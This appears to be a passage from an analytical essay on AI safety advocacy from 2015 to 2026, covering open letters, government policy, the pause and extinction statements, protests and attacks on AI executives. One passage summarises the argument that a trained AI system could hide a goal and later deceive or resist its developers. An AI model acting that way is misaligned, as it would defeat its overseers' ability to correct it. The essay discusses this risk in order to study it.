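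Six years later Horvitz and Selman helped to organise a very different meeting, at which the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers, economists, lawyers and safety advocates in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Max Tegmark, who hosted it, told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the organisers. The programme covered economics, law and the route to human-level AI, and included a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", where Bostrom, Selman and Musk spoke. The organisers admitted no journalists and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission.

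An open letter followed on 11 January, with over 70 initial signatories according to the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total later passed 11,000. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of modern AI, all signed. But signatories had to agree to little. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding "potential pitfalls". It doesn't mention extinction or recommend that anyone stop or slow down. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI and called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", could therefore sign it too. A signature is good evidence that a researcher thought safety research respectable, but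 almost no evidence that the researcher shared Bostrom's fears.

The letter brought in money. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that Musk announced a $10 million donation on 15 January for the research the letter had called for. On 1 July the institute chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000 of this. Bostrom's institute and its Cambridge counterpart received a joint grant of £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015). These sums were small for the technology industry, but a computer scientist could now work on AI safety with an ordinary research grant. Khatchadourian noticed that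 researchers applied for Musk's money instead of mocking it.

AI companies also set up safety teams, some of which proved fragile. Transformer credits safety-minded employees with persuading companies to set aside significant computing power for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. It also reports the worry that companies use such work for "safetywashing", to look responsible while they build ever more powerful models. OpenAI's experience gives that worry some support. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team on controlling superintelligence, but employees had no way to make it keep that promise. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, who had been in Puerto Rico and signed the letter, and Jan Leike. Both resigned the following May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety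 had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### Into government

Bostrom was already speaking to officials in 2015, including a presidential commission in Washington, but at first he and others like him changed little. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report on AI policy published in October 2016, discussed superintelligent machines without ridicule but concluded that long-term concerns about them "should have little impact on current policy".

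President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than developers were known to have used for any model at the time. The order also covered privacy, civil rights, immigration and jobs, so safety advocates were only one of the groups whose concerns it addressed.

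Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had already promised to repeal it in their 2024 platform, calling it dangerous and accusing Biden of imposing left-wing ideas on AI. Specialists had developed the order quietly and stayed out of public conflict, but it still became a partisan target within nine months of being issued, probably because any order carries the name of the president who signs it.

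Advocates fared better in Britain. In June 2023 the Conservative government chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair a taskforce on advanced AI. Hogarth had recommended Bostrom's book to friends in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*. He found it especially frightening that developers in an arms race would be unlikely to take the precautions Bostrom described. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. According to Transformer, the institute recruited leading technical staff from AI companies to test new models, and other countries set up similar bodies.

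Labour won the election in July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech, but the staff continued to test models for dangerous abilities. The US government's own AI Safety Institute also remained after Biden's order ended, though the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

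Both countries renamed the office but kept it. Trevor Levin had predicted that a government office would be easier to expand than to create. Such offices also seem hard to abolish, perhaps because officials of any party want somebody who understands the technology. However, neither office has the power to stop a company from releasing a model, and they may have survived because they posed so little threat.

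The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which insiders also helped to shape, is still in force. Transformer warned that the EU would weaken and delay it, and the delay has since happened. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that companies now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to meet the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models, which matter more for existential risk, took effect in August 2025. Because these rules are in a statute, no single leader can revoke them in a day.

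The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* claims that Bostrom's concerns influenced both Biden's order and the British summit. The influence is plausible, and in Hogarth's case the link is visible. But both events came after the open letters of 2023, and months after ChatGPT had made AI widely discussed. Officials might not have wanted to respond without the alarm these caused, but once they did, they could draw on ideas and specialists that academics had spent twenty years preparing, which is close to what Joseph Overton thought a think tank should do.

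### Did the Overton window move?

The two meetings are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison among AI researchers. Some who had considered an intelligence explosion a remote academic question in 2009 spent half a day on it in 2015. But between the meetings, deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had produced sudden advances in recognising speech and images. In October 2014, one professor told an interviewer that describing the content of a picture would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for pictures. The organisers also chose whom to invite to Puerto Rico, so the guests were not a representative sample of the field.

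Surveys give better evidence on that last point. Katja Grace, who signed the 2015 letter, and her colleagues have asked researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences about the future of AI. In 2016, 49% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it did. The figure was 69% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in 2023. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys.

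Most of the change came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so neither ChatGPT nor the campaigns of 2023 can have caused it. That counts in favour of quiet advocacy. Researchers became much more willing to support safety work without becoming more afraid, which is roughly what one would expect if advocates asked for research without insisting that catastrophe was coming. But only 15% to 21% of those invited answered the surveys, which began two years after Bostrom's book and so can't show its effect before then. AI also improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, which could have changed researchers' views without any advocacy.

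In November 2023 Bostrom told the interviewer Florence Read that public discussion of AI had shifted radically within six to twelve months. He attributed the shift mainly to technical progress, because people had seen for themselves how much each version of GPT improved on the last. His account is more believable because he had reason to claim more credit for his own work.

Counting newspaper articles, academic citations or references in parliament would not settle the question either. After 2014 the press ran both stories predicting doom and stories mocking such predictions, and a count would not distinguish between them. A researcher would have to read the replies to a speech on the subject to learn how other politicians received it. The count would also have to begin well before 2014 to show whether interest was already rising as the technology advanced.

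The academics also left some proposals outside respectable debate. In an interview for the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom called the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle", because the incentives to make progress were strong and the researchers were spread all over the world. His work helped to make research, testing and eventually reporting rules respectable, but not a pause. People who think a pause is necessary can fairly complain that the best-known writer on the danger treated their remedy as not worth discussing.

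### Leaving the public out

Critics of the insider route complain that it persuaded an elite and ignored everyone else. Transformer says that AI safety has traditionally excluded the public "by design", through closed meetings and long blog posts full of jargon. It cites a survey in which 17 prominent people in the field named its biggest mistakes. Among the most common complaints were that the field was too insular and argued too theoretically. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives, because acting on those motives tends to produce the same results as deliberately seeking power.

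Defenders can reply that secrecy had a purpose in 2015. Researchers who thought the subject disreputable could ask questions in Puerto Rico without being quoted in the press. The public would also have had little to do, since there were no bills to support and no dangerous products to complain about. And *Superintelligence* was a bestseller that anyone could read, though reading it gave people no say in policy.

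This defence is weaker for the period after 2022, when the technology was widely available and governments were writing rules for it. Even Anton Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, admits that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and the rest of the world, and that he has no solution to it. Alex McCoy, who works to build left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, warns that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what the law contains.

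What happened to Biden's order seems to support McCoy. Trump revoked it with little apparent political damage, whereas the moratorium on state AI laws failed later that year after members of his own party rebelled. The comparison is not quite fair, since a president can revoke an order alone and the moratorium needed the Senate. But the order had no organised voters behind it, and insiders could not mobilise any at short notice.

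### Did the warnings help to start the race?

A more serious charge is that early advocacy helped create the companies that now compete to build superintelligence. Transformer says that *Superintelligence* "partially motivated" the founding of OpenAI, and the founders' writing from the time provides evidence for this. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In May he told Musk by email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with Sutskever and others that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

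Altman's reasoning resembles an argument in Bostrom's 2003 paper. Bostrom thought that if superintelligence was possible, somebody would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to face the risk at some point. A superintelligence that turned out well could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If those technologies arrived first, humanity would have to survive them and then face superintelligence. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

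Some invented figures show how the argument works. Suppose that advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of extinction, and superintelligence a 20% risk. If superintelligence comes last, humanity survives all three with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, so the total risk is about 35%. If it comes first and then removes the other two dangers, the total risk is only 20%. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence itself above about 35%, it is better to wait, and the break-even point is lower if the extra years would have made superintelligence safer. The argument therefore depends on the words "with great care", which a founder in a race can easily forget while remembering "as soon as possible".

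Bostrom's defenders have a good argument that commercial incentives would have drawn investment into the wider AI race whatever he wrote. DeepMind's founders started their company in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014, some months before *Superintelligence* appeared. Deep learning was already producing results that companies could sell. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that even a 1% improvement in the software that recommends books on Amazon is worth a lot of money. His defenders could also argue that if somebody was going to found OpenAI, it was better that the founders had read about the dangers.

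The AI researcher Daniel Filan answered that last point by saying that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. DeepMind's existence also doesn't show that OpenAI made no difference, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the commercial rush of 2023. There is fairly strong evidence that the book helped persuade some of OpenAI's founders that the subject mattered, but much weaker evidence that the race would not have happened without it. The book may have brought the race forward, but nobody knows by how much.

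Early safety advocates had feared something like this, and some kept quiet about superintelligence because attention might start a race. Any vivid warning about a technology's power also advertises that power, so a louder campaign in 2014 might have had the same effect. But Bostrom's friendly manner may have added to the problem. He took care not to make developers feel like villains, so an ambitious reader could accept everything he said about the danger and still see building superintelligence as an honourable response. A campaign that treated it as shameful would at least have discouraged that conclusion, though perhaps it would also have made developers unite against their critics, as Bostrom feared.

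### Bostrom's fear of going too far

As public concern about AI grew, Bostrom began to worry that there could be too much of it. In his interview with Read, he described a "permafrost", in which AI becomes so stigmatised that nobody can say anything good about it and governments ban it permanently. He thought this was still unlikely, but less so than a year earlier. He said that people like to move in herds, and he feared a stampede. A permanent ban worried him for much the same reason as in 2003, that humanity might die out through some other technology, such as synthetic biology, without ever having had superintelligence to help. He now added that people need time to prepare for AI, so the order of inventions is not the only thing that matters.

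He said that AI was more dangerous than most people realised and that the best level of concern was slightly above the current one. He would like concern to rise to that level and stop. It is hard to see how anyone could arrange this, since a philosopher who carefully qualifies each sentence still can't control how far public concern rises.

According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom spent the first 80% of the interview on existential risk and only the last 20% on the danger of overshooting. The Daily Beast nevertheless ran a headline saying that AI "doomers" were starting to admit that they were going too far. The article did report that he thought concern was still too low, but it led up to his remark that the panic might be "like a big wrecking ball".

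## The record of open letters, books and protests since 2023

Bostrom gave that interview at the end of a year in which others had brought his subject to a much larger audience. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and two weeks later the Future of Life Institute asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Campaigners have since written letters and books and organised protests, and some heads of AI companies now also call for slower development.

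It is usually easy to find out what campaigners asked for and who joined them, but their effect is harder to establish because AI kept improving and would have worried people anyway. The best evidence comes from the few cases where a politician or a company answered a campaign directly.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Companies could keep selling their existing systems and continue other research. The letter asked companies and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. If companies didn't agree to the pause quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Its requests to policymakers included a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability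 for harm.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, was combative in tone. It described AI companies as locked in an "out-of-control race" and objected to leaving decisions about advanced AI to "unelected tech leaders". It quoted OpenAI's recent statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now".

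According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, as did over 1,500 professors in the first few days, and it later passed 31,000 signatures. Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added false names, including that of Yann LeCun, who had to say publicly that he hadn't signed.

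Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also wanted AI regulated. The institute had cited a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of language models, and its authors disowned the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, argued in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Musk had set up his own AI company the same month, so his signature did little to ease suspicion.

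Timnit Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors on the paper replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and distracts from harm that companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking artists' work (DAIR, 2023). They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products generate. They agreed with some of the letter's remedies, including watermarks for synthetic media, and also thought technology executives shouldn't decide alone. The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about present harms and had supported the EU's AI Act, but the two groups still disagreed about which danger deserved attention.

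Other objections were practical. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter called for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it, and Mitchell asked what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. Seven months later, President Biden used such a threshold in an executive order, though only to require reports.

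Critics also feared that other countries would catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, which was awkward because the institute admitted that the measures it wanted would also take longer than six months. Its better argument was that a joint commitment would free the companies' leaders to pause, which it believed they wanted to do but felt unable to do while their rivals continued. As a precedent, it cited the biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules. But those biologists were mostly university scientists halting their own work, with far less money at stake than the AI companies have.

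No leading company paused. In April 2023 Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present this as a concession. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) lists what had happened since the letter: a stricter draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress, meetings at the White House, and polls that showed widespread concern. The list doesn't show that the letter caused any of these. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, was gloomier, saying there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

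The institute's letter has a much clearer link to the EU's AI Act. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied with their own letter. They thought some of the institute's language alarmist but shared its central concern. They promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI and asked the European Commission's president and President Biden to call a world summit. The final Act contains such rules, although legislators had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before the institute's letter appeared. The campaign failed to get its pause but probably added urgency to a law already under way.

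### An article too blunt for the White House

Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but that the letter understated the danger. The important question, he wrote, was what would happen after AI became more intelligent than people. He thought that making such a system safe could take decades, and that nobody would survive to learn from a failed first attempt.

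He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for armies. Governments would shut down the biggest computing clusters, track every advanced AI chip sold, and keep lowering the limit on computing power as training methods improved. He argued that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

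The day after the article appeared, a reporter asked Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about both the letter and the article (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). She answered the question about the letter seriously, citing the administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and a review already under way. When the reporter quoted Yudkowsky's claim that "literally everyone on Earth will die", the room laughed, and she thanked the reporter "for the drama".

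This exchange is the best evidence we have of where the edge of the Overton window was in 2023. Jean-Pierre answered politely when asked about a temporary halt to the most advanced AI research, but the mention of human extinction drew a laugh. The exchange is weak evidence that Yudkowsky made the letter seem moderate, as the theory of a radical flank predicts, because Jean-Pierre answered the question about the letter first and kept returning to the same "comprehensive process" whatever the reporter asked. The reporter was also playing for laughs.

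People who shared Yudkowsky's worry disagreed about his article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter expected it to fail and make the field lose credibility. Another had sent it to four friends who didn't work on AI. One found it hard to see why AI would want to kill anyone, but concluded from the experts' concern that companies should slow down drastically. A second agreed that safeguards made sense but found the article overwrought. Four people are too small a sample to prove much, but their reactions varied more than either side had predicted.

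Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal provoked a more substantial argument. His defenders said that any serious treaty ultimately rests on force, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. One cited Israel's attacks on an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. But Israel is a nuclear power, and Iraq and Syria were not. A critic also pointed out that the proposal would apply even to countries that had never signed the treaty. Readers who put the chance of catastrophe below 20% thought it absurd to risk nuclear war with China to prevent it, but admitted that the risk would make sense if the chance were above 99%, as they took Yudkowsky to believe.

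The article helped bring at least one campaigner to the issue. John Sherman, who wants ordinary people to hear about the danger, told Transformer that he had known nothing about AI until he came across the article.

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign.

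| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Request | Halt the largest training runs for six months, then pass new laws | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority |
| Who is to blame | Companies in an "out-of-control race" | Nobody |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, kept the statement short on purpose. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact danger and its remedy, and that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. He first showed the statement to a few famous researchers, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then went to the companies, where some employees signed it.

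Hendrycks believed that many people in the field were worried but said so only in private. If each worried researcher thinks that only a handful of "doomers" agree, they all stay silent, and their silence reinforces that belief. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* therefore gives creating "common knowledge" as one of its aims, meaning that everyone knows about the others' concern and knows that the others know too. A list of names can create this knowledge even if it changes nobody's mind. The organisers also said in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring existential risk further into the Overton window.

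The statement had some success with politicians. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded that people would be concerned by such reports and that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. But he had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the statement came out, so it can't have been what first interested him. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is a better example. She read the whole one-sentence statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament that September, then proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. Reporters had laughed in March at the possibility she was now raising in a formal speech. Other events in the meantime, including Altman's testimony to the Senate and Hinton's departure from Google, had also helped.

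The contrast with the pause letter shows that public advocacy need not be confrontational. The statement reached newspapers and heads of government without accusing anyone, and its claim was graver than anything in the letter's request for a six-month pause. It also required little of its signatories. An executive could sign it and continue training a larger model, which nobody could have done after honestly signing the pause letter. Von der Leyen could likewise quote it without committing herself to any particular law.

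The statement still drew suspicion. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since a company that says its product could end humanity is also saying that it is very powerful. Other sceptics told Roose that AI was too immature to threaten anyone's existence and that bias and errors mattered more. Critics of the pause letter had made much the same complaint. The statement's milder text won over the heads of the companies but not the researchers who thought extinction was the wrong subject.

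### A book and a call for prohibition

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the blunt approach with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die.

Their argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern system until it behaves well in training. They don't write its goals directly, and nobody knows how to read those goals from the numbers. Their analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. In the same way, a system trained to be helpful might end up with a goal that only coincided with helpfulness during training. Once it was powerful enough, it would pursue that goal whether or not humans survived.

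The authors want an international treaty that bans further progress towards superintelligence. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, because a higher limit might let someone build a dangerous system in secret. As in 2023, they accept that governments might have to use force to uphold the ban.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a New York Times bestseller, and several reviewers found its case alarming and well told. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker dismissed it as unscientific and argued that people who predict doom help the industry by exaggerating what its products can do. Other critics accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but doubt that it is nearly certain. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book's comparison between AI training and evolution too loose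 because developers, unlike evolution, have intentions and can test a system, see what went wrong and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that such corrections work only while the system is too weak to resist or deceive its developers, and that the first attempt beyond that point has to succeed. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI will become dangerous gradually enough for people to learn from smaller failures.

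Sales and reviews are poor evidence of persuasion. Researchers at Harvard have since studied how persuasive the book's argument is by presenting it to an audience. The book helped its authors reach politicians. In February 2026, according to Transformer, they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, and Sanders has since warned publicly about existential risk. The book was much less successful at organising its readers. Its website invited people to pledge to march on Washington if 100,000 others did the same, but a supporter who checked in 2026 found only a little over 1,000 pledges.

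Five weeks after the book appeared, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Unlike the pause letter, it has no time limit and doesn't mention GPT-4 or any other model, so it won't go out of date when a new one appears.

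Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories, who then numbered over 50,000, as a bipartisan coalition. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015, about four times as many as signed the pause letter. The number means little, since anyone can sign online and it is tiny compared with an electorate. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the one-sentence statement.

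The variety of signatories is more impressive. In March 2023 only one man was demanding a worldwide ban with no end date, and reporters laughed at him. By October 2025 a retired admiral and a populist broadcaster could sign something similar without much embarrassment. That is evidence that the Overton window had widened on both sides of American politics, but perhaps only for people out of office, who don't have to win votes or draft laws and who make up most of the best-known political signatories.

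Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that no government could turn such a vague statement into policy. His objection has some force, because the signatories don't say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how scientists could reach one about a system nobody is allowed to build. Supporters can reply that voters often settle a law's purpose before specialists settle its details. But the coalition has yet to face its hardest question, which is how to enforce the prohibition, and its members might disagree completely about the treaty needed to do so.

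The Future of Life Institute has tried to keep the coalition together by broadening its message. In March 2026 it followed the statement with a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" about AI replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. More than 650 leaders and advocates then attended a one-day assembly in Washington, according to the institute. The institute also announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had that month directed state agencies to work with it on protecting families from dangerous AI companion apps. These are real gains among conservatives, but companion apps are far removed from the risk of human extinction, and Anton Leicht had warned that popular causes would draw the movement in this direction.

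### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in the spring of 2023 and held one of its first protests that May, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. It wants governments to agree on a pause by international treaty. Its protests have usually been small, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said, according to Transformer, that the people who best understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

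A small protest can still succeed if it is about something specific. In 2024 Google and other companies promised to be open about how they tested their most powerful models for dangerous abilities. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the full safety information only weeks later. That June, PauseAI's British branch held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London offices, with a few dozen people present. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the group, accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google said it had kept its commitments. PauseAI was only asking a company to keep its word, which made its complaint easy to support. The parliamentarians did not endorse a pause, but they publicly took up a protest group's complaint, which is more than most of the larger campaigns have achieved.

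In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, after attending a short PauseAI protest that he thought was too easy to ignore. Another activist joined him. Guido Reichstadter had already begun a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and someone in India fasted as well. The activists addressed the companies rather than governments, the usual target of hunger strikes. Trazzi told Transformer that the way to put pressure on a company is to turn up every day and make a nuisance of yourself.

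Trazzi asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing more advanced models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi ended his fast after a week, while Reichstadter lasted about a month. Neither Hassabis nor Amodei gave the strikers what they wanted. In January 2026, however, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. This is close to what Trazzi had requested, but nobody has shown that the fast influenced the answer. Hassabis had already often said that he would prefer a slower, more cooperative approach. It is also an easy promise to make while China and several American companies are still competing.

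Trazzi next organised a march in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race, again to ask company leaders for a conditional pause. It took place outside Anthropic's offices in March 2026, and Soares and Elmore spoke. By then the book had been a bestseller and polls showed widespread worry about AI, but according to Transformer the turnout was between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Most marchers were men, and nearly all were white. Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks talk of extinction will never bring out hundreds of people, but protests about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres will. The small turnout is consistent with his view, but also with the simpler explanation that people who worry about AI would rather spend their Saturday on other things.

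When members of Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, they let the police arrest them, partly because a trial would allow them to argue that the danger justified the blockade. In November 2025 an investigator for the public defender walked onto a theatre stage where Altman was speaking and tried to hand him a subpoena to testify. This got more coverage than the blockade, but the reports were mostly about the spectacle, and there is no sign that OpenAI changed anything because of it.

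### Threats and attacks

Later that month OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, though nobody attacked them. According to Transformer, the company and the authorities were responding to a threat allegedly made by a man said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI said that it had expelled him after he assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence, and that it had told the police it feared for the safety of AI developers. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

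In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police later arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers said they found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and that he had written online about existential risk from AI. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection with the first man, and police released them while the investigation continued.

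The first suspect had posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public Discord chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Many people with no link to AI safety reacted differently, and some joked online about paying the attackers' bail. Safety groups were therefore defending an executive they had criticised for years, while part of the public enjoyed the attack.

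The attack gave opponents of the movement an obvious argument that warnings of extinction are dangerous in themselves. Someone who really believes that a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that burning down its headquarters is the lesser evil. Transformer, which is sympathetic to AI safety, drew much the same connection between the suspect's apparent reasoning and the literature that warns of doom. Leicht had feared this guilt by association, and a group can't prevent it by forbidding its members to break the law when anybody can join its forum.

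But the 34 messages show that the suspect was interested in PauseAI, not that its campaigning made him violent. Others who heard the same warnings protested lawfully or wrote to their representatives. Transformer also observes that decades of grave warnings about climate change haven't led to a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, and suggests that political organisation gives angry people an alternative to violence. That is plausible, but one man's arrest can't confirm or refute it.

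Safety groups have sometimes dealt with dangerous language in their own ranks. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as director of public engagement in 2025 but parted with him just over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the companies' laboratories "and burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant only that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. The centre had built its best-known campaign on an inoffensive sentence, so it had more to lose from Sherman's remarks than a protest group would.

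### Warnings from inside the companies

People inside AI companies who warn the public know more than protesters about what the companies are doing, and some can act on what they say. They also have jobs, shares and rivals, which gives listeners a reason to be suspicious.

Earlier warnings from AI company employees were mostly about the right to warn. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter that mentioned human extinction but asked only that companies stop punishing employees who raised safety concerns and give them an anonymous way to do so. Shortly before, OpenAI had said it would no longer enforce agreements that forbade former employees to criticise it, after journalists revealed the agreements' terms. In July 2026, employees published another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about the speed of AI development itself.

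Amodei used almost the same words for the title of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) lists his three proposals: that independent evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others.

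The quick reaction of rivals was unlike anything the outside campaigns had achieved. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Musk, who had signed the pause letter three and a half years earlier and now ran a competing company, posted "Dario is right". But according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model because of its own concerns.

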